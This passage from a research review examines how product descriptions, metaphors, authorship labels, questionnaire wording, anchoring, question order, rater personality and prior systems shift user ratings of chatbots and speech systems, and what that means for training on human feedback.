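*Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Delft, used metaphors in a similar way but was not a replication. A chatbot guided 341 online workers through small paid tasks, such as classifying the beaks of birds in photographs. It presented itself as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or used no metaphor. All the metaphors except God came from pre-tests or earlier research in which people had judged them both warm and competent. The study therefore could not test whether presenting a chatbot as less competent improves its ratings.

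Workers rated the chatbot as less usable when it was presented as God than when it had no metaphor, at 4.14 versus 4.62 out of 5 in the photograph task and 4.20 versus 4.76 in a task that involved looking up birds on Wikipedia. Jung and colleagues suggest that presenting it as God raised expectations that a simple chatbot could not meet. They also suggest that workers who value their independence disliked taking orders from it. This second explanation is hard to rule out because the God version told workers "You shall help researchers", while the other versions were friendly. The metaphors also came with different pictures, so the experiment did not test the effect of the description alone.

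Otherwise the results showed no consistent trend. The "trained professional" metaphor scored 4.10 for usability in the photograph task, as low as "God", but 4.66 in the Wikipedia task. None of the metaphors affected how much the workers trusted the chatbot. *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (2024) also reports that the choice between human and non-human metaphors did not significantly affect the perceived intelligence of a voice assistant for health and finance questions (p = 0.50). That study compared kinds of metaphor, not levels of competence, so it does not contradict the toddler result. A direct replication, with the same bot under low- and high-competence metaphors and several hundred people, would be fairly cheap.

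### Beliefs about who or what is answering

Users can also be told about a system's motives rather than its abilities. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told people that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Everyone then talked with the same AI. People who thought it was caring found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

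That looks like assimilation, but the comparison groups people by what they came to believe, and the conversation partly shaped those beliefs. An especially pleasant chat could lead someone both to believe the system had caring motives and to rate it highly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also observed that beliefs can be self-reinforcing, because users who expect kindness write more kindly and a language model tends to answer in the same tone. In that case, describing the system as caring improves the conversation itself.

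Labelling finished replies avoids this problem because the text stays the same. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025), people described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. A language model had written the replies, but some were labelled as human-written. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar result for art. In that study, by Ragot and colleagues, people liked AI-generated art less when it was labelled as AI-made.

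These label effects need not involve expectations about quality. Sympathy from a person shows that somebody took the time to write, and a reader may reasonably value that effort separately from the words. Whether the preference is reasonable makes no difference for training, because the same text still gets a higher rating under one label than under another.

### Systems that do nothing

The strongest way to control for a system's quality is to have no system at all. Medical researchers give people inert pills to measure how much of a treatment's effect comes from expectation, and some researchers now do the same with AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments in which people did a task after reading either that an AI would adapt it to them or that nothing would. No AI adapted the task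 in either case. In the first experiment, descriptions of an adaptive AI raised expectations. In the second, people who had read about an AI that responded to their physical state also thought afterwards that they had performed better. The descriptions did not significantly affect the number of errors in either experiment.

Kloft and colleagues tried to lower expectations in the same way, but failed. They asked 66 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and analysed the results of 64. Electrodes on the participants' fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the task to their stress. One group read that the AI was reliable and had improved people's performance. The other read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened people's performance and increased their stress. Each person then did the task once with the AI supposedly on and once with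 it supposedly off.

People given a positive description of the AI and people given a negative one both expected to do better with it on, and their ratings hardly differed. On a standard usability questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100, the system scored 67.7 after the positive description and 64.6 after the negative one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the more specific questions, only the one about whether the AI had made the task easier showed a clear effect, with ratings of 4.19 out of 7 after the positive description and 3.36 after the negative one. Answers to the other specific questions were also somewhat more favorable after the positive description. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that descriptions leave ratings unchanged.

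The bad description may have failed because people did not read it carefully. To check, Kloft and colleagues gave it to 95 more people online and analysed the responses of 90. Half had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue. This half expected less of the AI, at 4.59 on a seven-point scale against 5.11 for the others. But a score of 4 meant the AI would make no difference, so they still expected it to help them a little, even though they had just confirmed that it made others perform worse.

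The toddler and teenager metaphors, by contrast, did lower expectations. Kloft and colleagues told participants outright that the AI made people perform worse, which contradicts a common belief about what AI is for. Participants may also have wondered why anyone would test a system known to be harmful. A metaphor contains no claim for a reader to reject, and everybody knows roughly what a toddler can do. The difference may also come from the questions asked, because someone can expect an assistant to be awkward to use and still expect AI in general to improve their performance.

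### The same language model under different names

Most people now meet chatbots through model names and published rankings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much this information matters. Each of their 162 participants worked with one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT series and three from Anthropic's Claude series. Beforehand, participants saw a page that gave the model's name and release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with others in its series. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, oversold the model for another third (for example, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it for the rest.

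Everyone then did three tasks in the same order. They tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the session they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and its intelligence from 1 to 7.

Before use, oversold models scored higher than undersold ones, at 4.21 versus 3.96 for usefulness and ease of use and 5.46 versus 4.79 for intelligence. After use, the two groups' ratings moved closer together, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained. They conclude that user evaluations partly measure what people were told. This would be assimilation, the opposite of the toddler result.

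The case for a lasting gap is weaker than it seems because the paper does not test whether the groups' final ratings differed. It analyses how much each person's rating changed, and finds that ratings fell more when the page had oversold the model more. But this would happen even if using the model had completely erased the page's effect. If two groups start 0.25 points apart and end level, the changes in their ratings must differ by 0.25 points. With 54 people per group, a difference needs to be about half a standard deviation to have a good chance of being detected. The initial gaps were only 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations, so any part of them that remained after use would probably be too small to detect.

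A second complication works in the opposite direction. Nobody can oversell the best model in a series or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold users had the weakest model and two thirds of the undersold users had the strongest. If the oversold users still gave slightly higher ratings at the end, they did so after using worse models. The effect of the description on ratings of the same model could therefore be larger than the remaining gap.

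The paper also contains some evidence of contrast. After the initials task, undersold users were more likely than others to report that the model had exceeded their expectations (an average of 2.37 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.06 for oversold users). The other two tasks showed no significant difference. The undersold users had better models on average, and better models produced better phrases in the initials task, so part of the difference may be due to model quality.

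The same caution applies to behaviour. In the task with the initials, users who were told their model was better than it was sent more and shorter messages, and they submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording. Morabito and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the description, but people with a weaker model may also have to ask more often. Comparing people who used the same model under different names would separate the two explanations. The study's design allows this comparison, but with only nine people for each combination of model and description.

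According to the paper, users gave their first ratings before they saw the page that described the model, so the page could not have affected those ratings. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the difference in perceived intelligence would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009) and the rest of the paper treats these ratings as a response to the page.

Morabito and colleagues also argue that people changed their ratings because of whether the model met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, and that the quality of what they produced made no difference. GPT-5 scored the quality. In a sample that people also scored, its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the phrases, although the human raters did not agree with each other much better. Such noisy scores could hide a real link between quality and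 ratings. And as with other direct questions about disconfirmation, an answer that the model exceeded expectations may only mean that the person liked it.

Stronger models led to better results, but how the page described them did not significantly affect quality. If the higher ratings from users who were told the model was better than it was did last, they did not reflect better work. Morabito and colleagues point out that this may not hold where an AI gives advice and the user decides whether to follow it. A flattering description can then make people accept more of the advice, including bad advice, which changes the outcome as well as the rating.

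### When does a good description help?

These experiments disagree about the direction of the effect, and they differ in so many ways that any explanation is partly guesswork. One possible explanation is the size of the gap between a system's description and its performance. The clearest contrast effect, in which ratings move away from the description, came from a chatbot that was described as a toddler but could book flights as well as a person. A chatbot described as God had a large gap in the other direction, and users rated it less usable than a chatbot with no metaphor. The gaps were much smaller when the descriptions were names of neighbouring GPT and Claude models, and there ratings seem to have leaned towards the description. Khadpe and colleagues' metaphors separated expectations by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, and Morabito and colleagues' pages separated first impressions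 by 0.25. This fits Anderson's combined view that ratings move towards the description when the gap is small and away from it when the gap is large.

The gap between expectations and experience does not explain all the results. In Raita and Oulasvirta's phone experiment, a good review raised ratings even when people struggled badly. It is also strange to describe a travel agent or an employer's chatbot as a toddler or a god, and that strangeness may affect ratings more than the size of the gap does.

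The marketing finding that ambiguity strengthens assimilation suggests another explanation, that descriptions raise ratings when users can't check them. Users can't see whether an AI is adapting a task to their stress or whether its motives are caring, and in those studies ratings either followed the description or did not change. They can easily see whether a travel bot finds a suitable hotel, and in that case the modest description led to higher ratings. The complaints about slowness in the MUMS study also fit, since anyone can notice a delay. Morabito and colleagues' study is evidence against this explanation, because its only sign of contrast came from the task with the initials, where quality is a matter of taste and checking is hardest. However, that task also came last, so its results may reflect the time people had spent with the model.

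Both explanations predict that a slightly flattering description of something hard to judge will raise ratings, and so will an absurdly modest description of something easy to judge. They differ on wildly exaggerated claims that nobody can check, such as that a chatbot understands its user better than any friend could. Only the explanation based on the size of the gap between description and system predicts that such a claim will lower ratings, and only if people notice the gap. An experiment could vary both factors by describing the same system in five or more ways, from far too modest to far too boastful, for one task that is easy to judge and one that is hard.

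A description can have either effect only if it changes what people expect, which is hard to do. People already expected a lot from Khadpe and colleagues' bot without any description, so praise could raise their expectations only a little. Kloft and colleagues' participants stayed optimistic even when the text contradicted their optimism. Both findings give reason to doubt that an ordinary product description changes expectations as much as the labels in the most successful experiments did.

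Outside the laboratory, descriptions also affect who gives a rating. The experimenters assigned each participant a description and had them use the system whatever they thought of the description, but real users can decline. In their third study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were much less interested in trying the bot under the low-competence metaphors. A travel bot advertised as a toddler would therefore be rated only by the few people willing to try it, who may be more curious or more patient than the users of a bot advertised as a professional. Its average rating could then be higher than the professional bot's even if the metaphor did not change how any individual user rated the conversation.

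## How much does the questionnaire itself shift the score?

Most users rate a conversation after it ends, so the questionnaire, like a description read afterwards, can affect only how they remember the conversation or how they choose an answer. The questionnaire's designer decides how to word the question, whether to show an example, what to ask first, what kind of scale to offer and when to ask.

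### Wording and instructions

Researchers seldom report the exact questions they asked. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, examined 81 randomly chosen papers on text generation. Of the 51 in which people had judged the output, only 8 gave the wording of the questions. Schoch and colleagues worry about questions such as "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which presupposes that A is more fluent. They also worry that raters may guess which system is the researcher's own and favour it. As some evidence for this, they cite an experiment by Dell and colleagues (2012) in which people tended to prefer a product if they knew that the interviewer had developed it, even when it was the worse one. The loaded questions, however, are invented examples, and nobody measured how much they would change ratings.

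*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that varied what raters read, though they used driving rather than conversation. People compared short drives in a simple game, in which a car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching the goal. A rater can judge a drive by its points or by the quality of its decisions, and the two standards can favour different drives. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. Questions about satisfaction leave a similar choice open. If every train is full, a traveller may rate the bad outcome or the assistant's handling of it, which may have been excellent.

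In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people chose between pairs of simulated driving videos to improve a self-driving car. Instructions that changed their beliefs about the car's abilities also changed their choices. Raters can therefore form expectations about a system they have never used just by reading the instructions. Their beliefs about how their answers will be used may also matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system.

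With chatbots, even changing what people are asked to judge can make little difference to the results. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's research lab, and at every turn chose between replies from two versions. The question was either which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human or which was more interesting. A larger version and a smaller one were practically tied on all three questions, with workers choosing the larger one 48%, 51% and 49% of the time. They chose a version with extra training on dialogue over one without it 80%, 81% and 71% of the time.

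### A reference reply worth 100 points

Anchoring occurs when the first number or example people see pulls their later judgements towards it. For instance, people guess that a jar holds more sweets if somebody has just asked them whether it holds more than a thousand.

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) looked for this effect in ratings of chatbot replies. Seventy-seven crowdworkers read excerpts from Reddit conversations and rated 50 sets of replies, in which three chatbots continued the conversations. They scored readability (whether a reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fitted the topic and context) using any number they liked.

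The experiment had a two-by-two design. It varied whether workers saw a reference reply, labelled as worth 100 for both readability and coherence, and whether they answered the two questions on one screen or on separate screens. The table shows each group's average rating and how well its members agreed, measured by the intraclass correlation. This is close to 1 when raters' scores rise and fall together from reply to reply, and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated.

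| Group | Average rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, no reference (18 people) | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen, with reference (22 people) | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, no reference (18 people) | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens, with reference (19 people) | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference raised the average by 14 points when both questions were on one screen and by 8 when they were on separate screens. In the one-screen groups, it raised readability by 18 points and coherence by 10.

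Some of this shift may not be bias, because the workers could use any number and the reference also defined 100 for them. Without it, 60 might mean "good" to one worker and "barely acceptable" to another, whereas workers who saw it would take 60 to mean something like "clearly worse than this reply". The two averages are therefore partly on different scales, and a fixed scale with labelled ends might have produced a smaller shift.

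The same reasoning explains why agreement mostly rose. The reference gave all raters the same unit and the same text to compare with. It helped most with coherence on a separate screen, where raters without a reference hardly agreed. Santhanam and colleagues think coherence is more subjective than readability, so an example of a fitting reply probably helped raters more in judging it. Agreement on readability, which was already high on separate screens, fell slightly.

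Raters can agree more without becoming more accurate. For example, if a chatbot takes up a point in the conversation that the reference reply ignores, raters who compare the two may all mark the chatbot down for being different, although its reply is just as good. They would then agree more because they all made the same mistake. The study had no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell whether the reference made the ratings more or less accurate. Choosing question wording by agreement has the same problem. According to Smith and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2019) tried several phrasings of their questions and kept those that produced the most agreement. Questions chosen this way may include some that mislead raters in the same direction.

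The agreement figures also make single ratings look more dependable than they are. For some small subgroups, the paper reports values below the minimum possible for an index of agreement between single raters, so the figures probably describe the reliability of a whole group's average. If so, the standard conversion gives an agreement between two individuals on readability, in the one-screen groups, of about 0.14 without the reference and 0.35 with it. A policy trained on one rating per conversation would be learning from ratings this noisy.

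Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the number or the example caused the shift, because everyone who saw one also saw the other. Separating the two effects would require one group that sees only the example and another that sees only the number. The raters were also reading conversations they had taken no part in and wanted nothing from. Someone who has just tried to book a train can also judge the system by whether they got a ticket, so they might pay less attention to a reference, but no experiment has tested this.

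### The order of the questions

An earlier question can act as an anchor even if it mentions no number. In *Order Effects in Usability Questionnaires*, Linek (2017) surveyed 96 users of the website of ZBW, a German economics library. They rated its homepage and up to three of its online services on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Half rated the homepage first and half last. All rated the site from memory, without doing any tasks first.

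The order made a large difference for one of the services, a portal where economists can publish papers. People who had already rated the homepage gave the portal 83.00 on average, compared with 68.67 from those who had not. Only 30 people knew the portal, 15 in each group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22 points. The order did not significantly change the ratings of the homepage, the online help or the literature search.

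Linek explains the result as a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves the impression of another. The portal had its own design and was an unusual service for a library, so users may not have connected it with ZBW until the questions about the homepage reminded them. The other services were more obviously the library's own, so a reminder would have added little. This explanation fits the pattern, but Linek assumed ZBW had a good reputation and did not measure it. Users' opinion of the homepage itself cannot have lifted the portal's score to 83, because they gave the homepage only about 74.

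Order can also change what a question seems to cover. If a survey asks how happy people are with their job and then how happy they are with life in general, some leave the job out of the second answer because they have already rated it. Linek looked for this effect in the correlation between ratings of the homepage and the literature search, which was 0.47 when the homepage came first but only 0.16 when it came last. This is consistent with people leaving the search out of a later homepage rating, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.099). A questionnaire for a dialogue system could have the same problem if it asks about speech recognition before overall satisfaction.

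### Scores, sliders and side-by-side votes

The type of scale affects which qualities count, and pairwise votes may reward length more than single ratings do. Smith and colleagues compared a normal BlenderBot, which had to write replies of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words), with a version that had no minimum length. People who read two whole conversations side by side preferred the normal version 77% of the time. When people talked with a single version and scored it from 1 to 5, the normal version scored higher in only 58% of comparisons between scores. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are much easier to see side by side. The comparison is imperfect because the scorers had taken part in the conversations, while the side-by-side judges had only read them. But the two methods gave almost the same result for the value of extra training on dialogue (70% and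 71%), so side-by-side reading does not simply exaggerate every difference.

Negative statements cause a different problem. *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* reports that the developer of a well-known questionnaire about technology at work initially mixed positive and negative statements, and people's answers grouped by tone instead of by topic. A person's answers to "easy to use" and "frustrating to use" may therefore differ partly because of how that person handles negative statements. Khadpe and colleagues measured usability with a questionnaire that contained both kinds of statements.

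Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings avoid such difficulties because they require almost no input from users. Frik and colleagues cite an analysis by Cooper and Zafiroglu (2025), which found that ChatGPT's feedback form encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages discussion among users.

Some researchers use a slider to avoid anchoring. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people read or heard replies and rated them on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The design copies that of PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of language models.

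Hiding the number removes one possible anchor, but ratings may still be erratic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of the pairs (136 of 683). One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such people have no real preference about a greeting and give a number only because they have to.

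In a second collection, people rated how harmful various requests would be. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version. This suggests that small cues can shift many judgements, but it does not measure a questionnaire effect, because the requests were reworded rather than the question.

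### First and last impressions

A designer can ask for one rating at the end or a rating after every turn. An overall rating requires people to combine many moments, and psychologists have found that the first and last items in a series often count for more than those in the middle. The last items tend to have the most influence when people judge right after the series ends.

Smith and colleagues had people judge each of a chatbot's six replies as it arrived and then score the whole conversation. In a regression predicting the final score from these judgements, later replies generally had larger weights, which suggests a recency effect. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) likewise reports that a successful suggestion in the last turn influenced the overall impression more than earlier turns did.

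Users may give later turns more weight for reasons other than faulty memory. Opening turns often consist of greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot, while contradictions and repetition show up only later. In a task such as finding a restaurant, the last suggestion may be the one the user accepts, so it is reasonable for it to count more. A better test would place the same good or bad reply at different positions in otherwise similar conversations.

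Early turns can also influence overall satisfaction more than later ones, as Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. They recruited 51 people to put their own questions to a search assistant, which was really a human with access to search engines. Participants went back over the conversation and rated every turn before giving the overall rating, which may have refreshed their memory of the beginning. In a search, the first answers may also determine whether users get what they came for.

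Rating every turn shows more precisely what went wrong. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues for this approach because an overall score can dilute the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied. But the designer still has to choose what to ask at each turn. In *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate the dialogue so far. Each rating depended partly on earlier turns, and the previous rating alone accounted for about 30% of the variance. Errors showed up more clearly in how much a rating changed than in the rating itself. The researchers suggest that asking about only the current turn might give a clearer picture. Stopping to rate each turn also makes the conversation less natural, and nobody knows how that affects the final score.

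### Generous and critical raters

The same experiment shows how differently people rate almost identical conversations. Engelbrecht and colleagues had 25 people search for a restaurant by voice in five scripted dialogues. A hidden person played prerecorded prompts, including deliberate misunderstandings, so everyone heard nearly the same thing. After each turn, participants rated the dialogue from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). Even after the first turn, ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Most people lowered their rating after an error, but some raised it, saying in interviews that they liked how the system had offered help and rephrased its question.

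Wolters, Gödde and colleagues later reanalysed these data in *Finding Patterns in User Quality Judgements* (2010). They used clustering, a statistical method that groups similar cases, and found 13 "critical" users and 12 "positive" ones. When the system failed to understand an utterance, critical users rated the dialogue 2.5 on average and positive users rated it 4.0. This gap exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers used reactions to errors to form the groups. The questionnaire at the end of the session gives a fairer comparison, because it played no part in the clustering. Critical users rated their overall impression of the system at 2.8 and positive users at 3.5.

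With 25 people, it is hard to know whether these are two real types or two halves of a continuous range. A second clustering method put 21 of the 25 in the same groups. Gender, experience with speech systems, attitude to technology and short-term memory did not predict which group a person was in.

Personality may explain a little of the variation in ratings. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, built questions about personality into a story told by an experimental chatbot. More agreeable users gave higher ratings, but agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variance. The true share could be larger, because the chatbot asked only two questions about agreeableness. Only 307 of the 760 users rated their conversation, and those who chose to hear the story gave higher ratings (3.63 against 3.00 out of 5).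 They may have been enjoying themselves more from the start.

Differences between people are about as large as the questionnaire effects. The 0.7-point gap between critical and positive users is 17.5% of the range from 1 to 5. Question order moved the library portal's score by 14% of its scale, and the toddler and teenager metaphors moved usability ratings by 11%. Random variation within one person is of similar size, since Ghafouri and colleagues chose their threshold of 15 points out of 100 because it was roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

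Random variation averages out over many ratings, as do differences in raters' generosity if raters are randomly assigned to systems. Smith and colleagues found that scores for single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they tested all their chatbots at the same time. A shift caused by the questionnaire remains however many people answer. If it is the same for every system, systems rated with the same questionnaire can still be compared, but comparisons across studies become unreliable.

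In training, too, adding 14 points to the reward for every conversation leaves the best action in every situation unchanged, because all the alternatives gain equally. A questionnaire changes what a policy learns only if it raises the scores of some behaviours more than others. Side-by-side votes may favour long replies, and a single rating at the end may favour a good last turn.

Rating style can also distort training if positive users react less to mistakes. After a failure to understand, critical users lowered their rating by 0.9 points and positive users by only 0.1. Averaged over all 25 people, the drop was about half a point, which understates how much the failure bothered half of them. Wolters and colleagues would therefore derive rewards mainly from critical users. They also warn that a policy trained on positive users might learn to make frequent errors, because these users tended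 to raise their ratings after an error. Their own averages do not support this, since positive users lowered their ratings slightly after a failure to understand and by a full point when the system got a detail wrong. Training on positive users would penalize errors too little, but it would not usually reward them.

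## Does it matter which systems a user has tried before?

People usually find the second automated travel line easier than the first, because they have learned how to give such systems dates and city names. If they also rate it higher, practice alone may explain the difference. Fatigue may lower ratings, since any system can seem tedious by the ninth call in a few days. Practice and fatigue build up whichever systems a person has tried, but two other effects depend on what those systems were like. A mediocre system may seem good after a bad one, which is called a contrast effect. Callers may also pick up habits, such as answering in single words, that suit one system but not the next.

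### Nine travel systems in a few days

All of these influences could have affected the 2000 Communicator experiment. Its organisers recruited 72 people to call all nine systems, in an order that varied from caller to caller, but only 49 called all nine. The trips came in a fixed order. According to Sanders, Le and Garofolo, in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, callers booked seven prescribed trips, then planned a business trip and a holiday of their own, all within a few days.

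Since everybody booked the trips in the same order, the experiment could not separate the effects of practice and fatigue from the difficulty of the trips. Lower ratings in the last two calls might mean that callers were tired, or that real trips are harder to book than prescribed ones. Comparisons between systems are safer, because the order of the systems varied and each one was used for different trips. These comparisons are somewhat weaker because 23 people did not finish. If a bad system made some callers give up, the systems they would have called next are missing ratings from the least patient people.

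Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues came to believe that callers had adapted to the least flexible system. Someone who has learned from a rigid system to answer one question at a time may keep doing so with a system that understands whole sentences, and never find out that it does. This was their interpretation, not a measured order effect. They later worried about a competing explanation. Callers received the prescribed trips as tables, with a line each for the destination, the date and so on, and may have thought their job was to read out the entries. If so, the tables would have made callers passive with every system, whichever ones they had tried before.

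In 2001 the organisers instead gave callers the prescribed trips as recorded descriptions and had each caller use a single system for up to six months. About 200 people made usable calls across eight systems. Some were asked to make four calls about real trips, and others were asked to make ten calls, six of them about prescribed trips.

The results provide little evidence about the effect of order. Satisfaction with round trips was higher than in 2000, but any of several other changes could have raised the ratings. The developers had since worked on improving their systems, and the median share of misrecognised words had fallen from 24.2% to 17.3%. The callers were now all frequent travellers, and they received a bonus for completing a booking.

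A few results are consistent with the idea that people who try many systems judge each one by comparison. Sanders and colleagues found that recognition errors were more strongly related to satisfaction in 2000 than in 2001. In 2001, callers' willingness to use a system regularly stayed near neutral until it got more than 35% of words wrong. A caller who had used a more accurate system the day before might mind errors more. But errors also did more damage to the bookings in 2000, which could explain the stronger relationship without any comparison between systems. The PARADISE formula also explained less of the variance in satisfaction in 2001, which Walker and colleagues attributed to more varied tasks and callers as well as to the change of design.

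Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues compared the eight systems of 2001 in *DARPA Communicator*. System 6 could not book cars or hotels, yet its callers were significantly more satisfied than those of system 3, which could. System 6 also misrecognised fewer sentences, which may explain the difference. People may also not miss a feature they have never seen another system offer, but this comparison does not establish that.

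The 2001 design allowed a direct test of whether ratings rise as people get to know a system. The callers with ten calls booked two complicated trips before their real ones and two of the same kinds afterwards, always with the same system, so the ratings for the two pairs could be compared. None of the three papers on the 2001 data reports this comparison, although the organisers had chosen the design partly to study the effects of expertise.

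### What counterbalancing cannot remove

Counterbalancing deals well with practice and fatigue, but not with contrast. Suppose people who try only system A rate it 3.0 on average, and people who try only system B rate it 3.5. Now everyone tries both, half in each order, and the rating of the second system shifts away from the first by 40% of the 0.5-point gap between them, or 0.2 points.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Gap |
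|---|---|---|---|
| Each tried alone | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A first, then B | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| B first, then A | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two orders | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

The experiment is perfectly counterbalanced, and it still reports a gap of 0.7 where separate groups would have given 0.5.

If fatigue makes users take 0.3 points off whichever system they try second, A and B each lose 0.3 points in half of the sessions, so both averages fall by 0.15 and the gap between them stays the same. Contrast does not cancel in this way when the order is swapped, because A only ever follows a better system and B only ever follows a worse one.

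In general, if the gap is d and the shift is a fraction c of it, the counterbalanced gap is d·(1 + c). The same formula applies to nine systems tried in every possible order, as long as each rating shifts only away from the system just before it. If ratings shift towards the previous system, c is negative and the gap shrinks. With c = −0.4, a gap of 0.5 would shrink to 0.3.

In this example, the ratings still rank the two systems correctly, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know which is better. But the size of the gap would mislead a developer deciding whether B is worth its extra cost, or anyone comparing the gap with one from a between-subjects study.

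A common check for order effects, comparing the average rating of whichever system came first with the average of whichever came second, would also miss the problem. Here both averages are 3.25, since (3.0 + 3.5)/2 = (2.8 + 3.7)/2. A better check compares the gap between the systems when they were rated first (0.5) with the gap when they were rated second (0.9). Researchers can also keep only each person's first rating. That eliminates carry-over, but it turns the study into a between-subjects design with half the data.

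Speech habits can instead narrow the gap. If A is rigid and B flexible, callers who have just used A might give B such clipped answers that B's rating drops by 0.3. B would then average 3.35 over the two orders. If A's rating stayed at 3.0, the gap would be 0.35, which understates B's advantage. This is what would have happened in the Communicator experiment if its organisers' interpretation is right. Contrast and habit could also both affect ratings and partly cancel, so the counterbalanced gap might look about right by accident.

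Some researchers try to prevent carry-over with instructions. In *Substance over Style* (2025), 31 people each talked with five coaching chatbots in random order within a 90-minute session. The researchers asked them to treat each conversation independently, as if they were consulting a new expert. This may help people to repeat their background story each time, but it is hard for them to forget how good the previous chatbot was.

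### Studies that measured the effect

The largest effects come from studies of synthetic speech. Researchers usually have listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5 and average the results. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 voices, old and new, including some recordings of real people. They then had new listeners rate only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 of those voices. Nobody took part in more than one test.

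One voice lost 1.28 points when people heard it only among the best eleven, where it was the worst. Five of the eleven were natural speech. A professional audiobook reader gained 0.15 points. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to people's tendency to use the whole scale, whatever they are rating.

The drop of 1.28 points is the most extreme case and probably overstates the effect of the other voices in the test, because the new tests also had different listeners from the old one. The same voice had already dropped 0.89 points in the test with 23 voices, so going from 23 voices to 11 lowered its score by about another 0.4 points, which is still a lot for an unchanged recording. Listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave more high scores than low ones.

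Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a retest of three voices from 2013 alongside four modern ones. The old voices' ratings fell by a full point and kept their order, but a difference between two of them was no longer significant. The presence of better voices had moved the old ones' ratings closer together at the low end of the scale. So a wider range of systems can shrink the difference in ratings between two of them, even though trying only those two might widen it.

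*Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020), the closest match to the worked example among studies of conversation, compared a chat survey with an ordinary one. In one experiment, separate groups filled in the two versions. In another, 200 people filled in both, half in each order. The people who tried both favoured the chat on all six measures of user experience, and by larger margins than the separate groups had shown, as we would expect from contrast. Trying both versions may also have made it obvious which one interested the researchers.

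The order of the two surveys had no significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.281). But with a hundred people per order, the study would probably have missed a shift of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, and a shift that small could still widen the gap noticeably.

A small study of robots shows the same pattern more vividly but less reliably. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people gave feedback to a cute robot and a normal one. They rated the first robot they saw higher overall than the second, at 3.86 against 3.35, which may be fatigue or fading novelty. For cuteness, the ratings moved apart:

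| | Cute robot | Normal robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| Seen second | 4.29 | 2.43 | 1.86 |

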